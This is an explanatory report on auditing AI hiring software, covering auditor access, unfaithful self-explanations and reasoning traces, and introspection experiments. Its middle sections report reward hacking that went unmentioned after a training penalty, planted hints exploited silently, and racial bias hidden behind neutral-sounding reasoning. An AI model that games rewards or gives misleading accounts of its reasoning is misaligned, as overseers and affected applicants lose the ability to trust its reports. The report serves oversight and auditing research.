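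Sometimes a planted fault is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller set that the AuditBench team also released. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model. An auditor who reported no fault in the other six might have been right. The paper's method, a limited form of retraining, worked on all seven, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for letting auditors retrain models.

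There is less evidence on natural faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. They asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Reading activations may still help an auditor notice a problem, which this experiment did not test.

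### Giving auditors access safely

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. A thief could copy the weights, a competitor could learn from the documents, and training data may contain personal information. When Google lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

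Under one proposal, auditors would send their tests to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model and return only the results. The auditors could develop the tests on a mock model first. Some results could help someone reconstruct the weights, so the two sides would need a way to settle disputes about particular requests. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive material, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in competitive decisions. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

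Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worked out these arrangements in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and rated the security risks of different kinds of access. Being able to change a model's internals was the riskiest, because an intruder could remove safeguards or insert a hidden flaw. Sending queries was among the least risky, but even that could let a competitor train a copy on the answers. The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

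Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access the evaluation requires, for a limited time, with logged sessions and credentials that expire automatically. As an example of the risk, they cite Meta, which shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023 without adequate restrictions. The full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

Retraining requires the riskiest kind of access, so the report recommends doing it in an isolated environment. An auditor who retrains a separate copy cannot damage the model that customers use, although someone could still steal the copy. An auditor of hiring software could start with test CVs and the vendor's documents, and ask for deeper access only if these raised a question that could not be answered from the software's outputs.

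The names for levels of access also cause confusion. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access. RUSI, following *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), counts it as grey-box, an intermediate level. RUSI includes training data and internal documents in white-box access. An audit report should list what the auditor could do, because the label alone does not make this clear.

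Personal data is a harder problem, because auditors often need the most sensitive details. They cannot test a hiring system for racial bias in real decisions without knowing applicants' race. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk when evaluators see training data, and recommend sharing as little as the evaluation needs. An employer could keep applicants' records and run the auditor's program on them, returning only totals for each group, instead of handing the records over as pymetrics did. This would protect applicants' privacy, but the auditor would have to trust the employer to run the program on all the records.

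## What a model says about its own reasons

An auditor who cannot get a model's weights or its developer's documents can still ask the model why it decided as it did. This takes little effort, and the answer comes in plain words. If the logistics company's language model gives an applicant 2 out of 5, it will add, when asked, that the CV shows too little planning experience. But the auditor cannot easily tell whether planning experience affected the score.

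### How a model produces an explanation

An answer like this is called a self-explanation. The model writes it as it writes everything else, one token at a time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process gives the model no information about how it reached its decision, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Other researchers test this claim directly in experiments on introspection.

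A reason the model writes after the score cannot have affected the score, and almost any CV contains something that would justify a score of 2. A reasoning trace comes before the score, so its words can affect the result, but the CV and the instructions can also affect it in ways the trace does not mention. If a recruiter asks for a reason a month later in a new session, the model processes the CV again, and its explanation is at best about that second reading.

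Asking for a reason can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking language models for explanations made their predictions less accurate. An auditor who adds "explain your score" to the employer's instructions is therefore testing a slightly different system from the one that rejected the applicant.

Readers cannot tell from an explanation's wording whether it is faithful. Developers train models to write coherent, helpful text, and models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment.

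### Planting an influence

The usual test goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to the prompts for hard reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their written reasoning did not mention the biasing features.

An auditor could do the same with software that screens CVs. The auditor has the model score a CV, adds a note that a senior manager expects this applicant to fail, and has the model score the CV again. If the score drops, the auditor looks for the note in the model's explanation. Over many CVs, this gives an acknowledgement rate:

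acknowledgement rate = influenced cases in which the explanation mentions the note / all influenced cases

If the note lowers the score of 40 CVs out of 200, and the explanation mentions it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 160 cases do not count, because an explanation can properly leave out a note that had no effect. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions and found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

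The rate at which a model acknowledges one kind of influence may not hold for another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) found that models' self-reports are also easy to shift. Four leading models rated their own distress lower after using a tool described as restoring equilibrium, although the tool did nothing and their task was still impossible.

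The test also becomes less informative as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted hints influence stronger models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores crude hints could still give false reasons for its ordinary decisions.

### Supplying what the model called missing

Another test uses the model's stated reason. If a model turned down a candidate for lacking something, the tester can supply the missing thing and ask again. Rastogi ran this test on six small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (September 2026). The "candidates" were encyclopedia entries on subjects such as films, so the results may not apply to job applicants.

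Llama 3.1 8B had to choose from six short film profiles to answer which of two films had the director who died later. It picked one and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence did not need to be true, because the test only required the kind of fact that the model had called missing. With this sentence added, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original choice.

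Rastogi ran this comparison in three designs and counted the cases in which only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the edited candidate:

| Design | Only the missing fact caused a switch | Only the irrelevant sentence did | Odds ratio | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | No |
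| First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | No |

The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second. In the first design, the missing fact moved the choice clearly more than the irrelevant sentence, although the plausible range for the ratio is wide, from 1.54 to 8.26. The effect did not replicate in the other two designs, though both results point in the same direction and the second design may have been too small to detect a real effect. Rastogi also found that the relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in how naturally they read, and the first result was weaker among the pairs most alike in this respect. This is modest evidence that stated reasons sometimes matter.

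The models' stated reasons seldom settled the choice. Rastogi supplied a missing date in 594 cases where the question was which date came first, and the models switched to the repaired candidate in only 59. A candidate can lack several things, so a stated reason may be genuine even if addressing it doesn't change the result. But an applicant who reads "no forklift licence" in a rejection letter will probably assume that getting the licence would help.

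The strongest result was unrelated to the content of the reason. In the six-option design, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the candidate the model had named as rejected or to one it had not mentioned. In 36 cases the model switched only when the sentence was added to the named candidate, and in 9 only when it was added to the other. An auditor who adds a certificate to a CV and sees the score rise should therefore check whether an irrelevant line has the same effect.

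Rastogi also compared the models' complaints with the profiles and found that, in about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model had called missing. Anyone with the stored input can make this check without rerunning the model.

Errors in the testing software can affect the results too. An early version of Rastogi's program recorded a model's choice as the option it had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses where this could be checked. With that version, the study would have reported six significant effects instead of four across all its comparisons.

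### Predicting similar decisions

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in February 2026. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting which employees would leave, and choosing whom a car should hit. In most datasets, the cases in a pair differed in at most two facts.

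For each pair, the model decided the first case and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would decide the other case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered, where A is the predictor's accuracy:

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

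If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it corrects a net 10 of every 30 wrong predictions, a gain of 33%. Gains in the study ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

An explanation might help the predictor just by being sensible, whatever its source. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the substitutes. This consistent advantage suggests that the models had some information about their own decisions that other models lacked. But because the advantage was small, an auditor could get most of the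 benefit from a different model that had no part in the decision.

Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have inferred a rule that the model did not follow.

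Explanations were much more informative in some subjects than in others, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues add that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that they tested models with no clear incentive to hide their reasons. Their results are consistent with Rastogi's, since explanations can be informative about a model's decisions in general and still be wrong about a particular rejection.

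### What reasoning traces mention

A reasoning trace might reveal more than an explanation written afterwards. Young tested this with 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that someone had taken it from the answer key without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

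The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model size predicted this rate poorly, and the kind of hint mattered more. Traces acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

All these figures come from one grader, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also graded the same cases by searching for telltale phrases and sending unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, partly because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, even if it played no part in the argument. Young did not check either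 method against human judgements, so neither set of figures is clearly the right one.

The wording of the hints probably also matters. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the graders used different criteria. A vendor that advertises a high acknowledgement rate should therefore have to state which influences it planted and how it graded the traces.

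### The trace and the visible answer

A recruiter usually sees the model's final answer, while the trace stays in a log or with the provider. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases from the same experiment by searching each for words related to the hint:

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
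| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with hint words only in the trace varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed a hint in 819 cases without using any hint words in its visible answers, though they appeared in 93.0% of its traces.

These figures are rough because the search missed paraphrases and counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Visible answers are also much shorter than traces, and the questions didn't ask what influenced the answer, so leaving out a hint is weak evidence that a model was hiding it. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, an auditor who reads only the visible answer will miss influences that the trace would have revealed.

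Auditors may not get the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw trace from the summary that some providers release instead. A summary can leave out hesitations and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but an auditor should find out which one the log contains.

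### A training accident at Google

A developer can make reasoning traces less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacks" to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the hacks or by no longer writing about them.

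Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who measured progress by searching the reasoning for talk of cheating would have concluded that the model was improving.

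In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning so that the penalty no longer acted on it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence comes from only one small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa say Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and they cite this run as an example of why.

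Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep traces informative. Young reports that models that Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, learned to exploit planted hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not exist yet.

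An auditor cannot tell from a trace whether training has shaped it in this way. The developer's training records could show whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, which is one reason to ask for documents as well as logs.

### Hiring bias that the reasoning did not mention

The most relevant evidence for employers comes from Karvonen and Marks, whose realistic hiring tests found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. In some of these tests, the models wrote brief reasoning before answering "yes" or "no". The reasoning did not reveal the bias, and consistently gave neutral-sounding grounds for biased results.

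This happened even when the CV did not state the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised CVs saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. This line also biased the models' decisions, and again there was no sign of it in their reasoning.

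A college can also suggest prestige or a region, so the researchers looked for evidence that race was responsible. They used a separate set of invented cases to find the direction in the models' activations that corresponded to race, then neutralised it while the models read the CVs. The bias shrank substantially, and across all their tests this method reduced racial and gender gaps to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The activations therefore contained evidence about the cause that the written reasoning lacked.

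Reading more traces one at a time might not have helped. Suppose a model accepts a CV that lists one college and rejects the same CV when it lists another. Its trace might cite strong technical skills in the first case and a lack of management experience in the second. Both statements are true of both CVs, and each decision looks reasonable by itself. An auditor can see the bias only by comparing the two decisions, or by comparing interview rates across many such pairs.

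Traces sometimes do reveal bias. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to be biased, and the traces often revealed the bias when it concerned race. Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more likely to mislead when sex, race or age changed than when it stayed the same. The explanations misled more often when education or occupation changed. The researchers attributed the misleading explanations mostly to the models' difficulty in describing complicated judgements, and found little sign that the models were hiding social bias.

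These results may differ because the tasks differ. Sex and race are useful for predicting incomes in old census data, and little in that task discourages a model from mentioning them. In the hiring tests, the instructions told the models not to discriminate. Neither study tested this explanation. But an employer's software will usually have instructions like those in the hiring tests, so a trace that never mentions race is poor evidence that race had no effect.

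### Using a stated reason in an audit

A stated reason gives an auditor something specific to check, and the easiest check is against the stored input. If the logistics company's model gives a ten-month gap as its reason, the auditor can check the original CV and find no gap. The explanation would then be faithful to how the model decided, but the decision would still be wrong. If the CV already lists a skill that the model reported as missing, the auditor has found an error that may affect other applicants.

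When the stated fact is correct, the auditor can test whether it mattered. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is a lack of experience with inventory software. The auditor runs the stored CV 50 times unchanged, 50 times with a line about such experience, and 50 times with an irrelevant line of the same length. If the applicant passes 10, 31 and 12 times, the missing experience had a real effect. If the applicant passes 10, 30 and 31 times, the irrelevant line helped about as much as the relevant one, so the test doesn't support the stated reason. The auditor needs repeated runs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, a model's answer can change between identical runs or when a comma is removed.

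Stated reasons are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. An auditor who reads in a trace that an applicant is too old for the team has strong grounds to investigate, and should keep the trace and test the effect of age across many CVs. Those tests are necessary even if age never appears in the traces.

Auditors also need to know whether the person or model reading the traces can recognise a bad argument. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models check other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The checkers saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They gave exactly the right verdict on 42% of one model's analyses, while a checker that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across the three models whose analyses they checked, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people who judged the same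 material agreed with each other much more than the checkers agreed with either of them, so missing information does not fully explain the checkers' failure.

For this reason, Li and colleagues want any claim based on a trace to come with a statement of what the reader saw, what the claim is about, and which steps in the argument someone has tested. An auditor of the logistics company might write that the raw traces were available for all 1,000 applications, that two people read 100 of them and found no mention of age, and that nobody tested whether the traces reflect what produced the scores. That would support a finding about what the traces contain, but not a finding that the software ignores age.

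In rejection letters, US lenders must name the factors they actually considered or scored. The European Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. A company that copies a language model's explanation of its own decision into a letter does not know whether the letter meets either standard. It would first have to check the stated facts against the person's file and test whether they affected the decision, as an auditor would.

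## Whether a model can observe its own internal states

A language model's explanation of why it rejected an applicant could give an auditor evidence that is unavailable from the model's inputs and outputs, but only if the model can observe its own internal states. Otherwise, the explanation is no better than an outside guess. The auditor could also put the same question to a different model. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were only slightly more informative than those from another family of models.

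### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists first encountered this problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

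In a 1931 experiment, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging. Then, typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported using the hint, even after persistent questions. Everyone who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

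Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it. Such judgements are right when the true cause is obvious, so a correct explanation does not prove that someone observed their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson may have been too pessimistic about people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and compared their accounts of how they chose with the process their choices revealed. Across five studies, the accuracy of these accounts varied a lot but was often high.

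Language models show something like the stockings effect. The CV-screening models in *Can AI Judge You?* picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. A model trained on human writing can easily give a more respectable reason for its choice than the order of the CVs.

### Two conditions for introspection

In AI research, introspection means that a model reports its internal states by accessing them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for it. One is privileged access: the report must depend on information about the model's states that an outside observer lacks. For example, a person can feel their own hunger, while others have to infer it.

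A model can seem to have privileged access to its internal states when it does not. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reported its temperature setting. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, a guess anyone could have made by reading the sentence.

The other condition is that the model represents the state as its own, which Singh and colleagues call second-order computation. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it passes a threshold. It might detect alterations reliably without representing anything about its own processing. An auditor could still use such a program, just as people use smoke alarms that have no concept of fire. But a model that can report one kind of internal change may be unable to report why it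 rejected an applicant.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by checking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. In a typical example, Llama had to predict the second character of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

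On new tasks, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, but not on any predictions about the new behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

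Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute the start of its answer internally and then read off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access but deny that it is second-order computation, because the model would only be doing its ordinary task and reporting part of the result.

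The advantage disappeared on the question closest to an audit, which was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. After the researchers trained both models to predict this, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. An auditor who wanted to know whether a manager's note had swayed a hiring model would have done slightly better to ask a second model trained to predict the first, and could have found out for certain by rerunning the hiring model without the note.

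These models also needed special training to predict themselves well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without such training on questions about language, and found no sign of privileged access after accounting for how similar two models' internal predictions were. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

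### Injecting a concept

In another kind of experiment, researchers change a model's internal state and ask the model about the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To find the activations for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. In a separate conversation, Lindsey added the difference to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one.

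Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

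These rates would make a positive report far more useful than a denial. Suppose someone has altered a model in 50 of 100 cases, and the model reports 20% of the alterations with no false alarms. Its ten positive reports are all correct. But it denies an alteration in the other 90 cases, and 40 of those denials are wrong, so a denial lowers the chance of an alteration only from 50% to 44%.

The model also did much worse when nobody told it what to look for. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Even successful reports contained details that may have been invented, such as how the injected thought felt. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

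### Training and prompts change the answer

A model's denial may partly reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, then removed the direction in the model's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The paper suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse.

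The prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections by default, even though its activations contained clear signs of them. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. An employer or vendor who writes a hiring model's instructions could therefore change what the model reports about itself without changing how it makes decisions.

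Smaller open models may not report changes to their own computations at all. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate an altered run as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the pooled score was 0.5007. Yet the information was available in the activations of two of the models, where a trained probe detected the alterations 75.0% and 95.8% of the time.

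The test may explain part of this failure. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found signs of introspection in models with as few as 2 to 3 billion parameters, using measures designed to avoid the problems of yes-or-no questions. Ferrara also found that one model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after an alteration. A model trained to report this kind of alteration correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

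### What the successes may measure

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Classifiers that saw only the input words matched or beat the models, so the task did not require privileged access to the activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

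They also added a third, "gaslight" condition to Lindsey's test, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. A model that can detect interference with its activations should be able to tell this from a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both passed Lindsey's original test but also reported injections in gaslight trials. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

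Singh and colleagues write that four open models confused the two conditions, but the models are not equally good evidence. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the harder test, as did Llama and Qwen3. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection even in the simpler test, so it had shown no ability that needed explaining. The researchers could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original Claude models. Those models showed some ability to tell injected concepts from text, because they could copy a sentence correctly while reporting an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected as they read it.

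Locating a change may also be easier than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The fully trained model, OLMo 3 32B, answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the change was made at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was made at the seventh. Even before the model was trained, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The network's structure alone carries some trace of the change to later words, so a model can learn to report the location without any general ability to inspect itself.

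### Evidence from inside the models

Mechanistic studies, which trace how a model computes its answer, give a more favourable picture. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked three models where it was. They found two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. "Gate" heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads helped select the position it reported. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position.

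This shows that the reports depend on the internal change. Equally large changes in random directions did not produce accurate reports. Zou and colleagues therefore argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. But the reports were often wrong. Average accuracy on injected runs ranged from 44% to 66%, even though the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. When the researchers shuffled the digits that labelled the positions, Llama 3.1 8B reported a change in about 87% of the runs that had none, up from 30% with the digits in order.

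In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau studied something closer to a hiring decision. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters with hidden, randomly chosen preferences, such as how much the noise and price of a washing machine mattered. They inferred the model's preferences from its choices, then asked it in separate sessions to state them as numbers.

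Partway through training, the model already chose well, but its stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with the ones it acted on. With more training on choices alone, this rose to 0.83. To find out why, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means they are the same, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw partly on the same internal process as the choices.

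Versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their stated preferences were negatively correlated with their choices. Auditors could face the same problem with a hiring model that scores applicants consistently but states priorities opposite to those it applies.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models do not report their internal states reliably, developers could try to train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing analysis methods to produce tens of thousands of example explanations of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained several models to explain patterns in Llama's activations, for instance by answering "city names" for a pattern that is active on "Tokyo" and "Paris".

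Another model graded the explanations against reference descriptions. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3 8B and 63.9 for Llama 3.1 70B. Singh and colleagues reply that a model naturally has an advantage with activations in its own format, and that this is not introspection. The data partly support them, since the 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations. But on a harder test with complete activations, the smaller model still led clearly, 49.7 to 33.8.

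Such training might correct some errors in the examples it uses. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of similar models' predictions. The trained models often produced explanations that fitted their own behaviour better than that of the models they were meant to describe. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour throughout.

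### What this means for an audit

Even if a hiring model passed Lindsey's test every time, an auditor would know only that it can report a strong, artificial change to its activations. If an applicant's age affected the score, it would do so through the model's ordinary processing, perhaps only slightly, and the model might miss this. The model might also report one real reason and leave out another, or repeat something it learned about itself in training, such as "I do not consider age". *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out that such stored self-knowledge can fail in situations that training did not cover.

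Better introspection would not guarantee honest reports either. Lindsey notes that it might make more advanced deception possible. Even perfect introspection would not reveal a fault outside the model, such as the misread date in the logistics applicant's CV.

For now, an auditor should not treat a model's self-report as evidence that a hiring or medical decision was sound. This could change with a different kind of experiment, in which researchers use realistic decisions with known causes, including weak causes and unwelcome ones such as age, and ask the model for its reasons without suggesting what to look for. At employers or hospitals that were not part of the training, its reports would have to be more accurate than those of another model trained on the same past decisions, with few false alarms. They would also have to stay accurate after a developer had trained the model to give reassuring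 answers.

Researchers would also need to check the reports against the model's internals, as Ferrara recommends. The method from Atkinson and colleagues is a step towards this, because it can help distinguish models that report accurately from those that don't, without relying on the reports themselves. But it requires white-box access, and an auditor with that access could also test directly whether age affects the score.

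## Using a model to judge its own work

A model can check its own decision without introspection. It can reread a CV and the score it gave, and look for mistakes as any reviewer would. Coding agents, for example, already review their own changes before anyone adopts them.

Suppose the logistics company wants to check every score before it rejects anyone. It could ask the scoring model, in the same conversation, whether the score is right. It could also paste the CV and the score into a new conversation with the same model, or send them to a different company's model. A new conversation hides the model's earlier answers but doesn't change its training. A different company's model was trained differently, but perhaps not differently enough to avoid the same mistakes.

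### The same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as checkers of code and computer use. They kept each action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In a second format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

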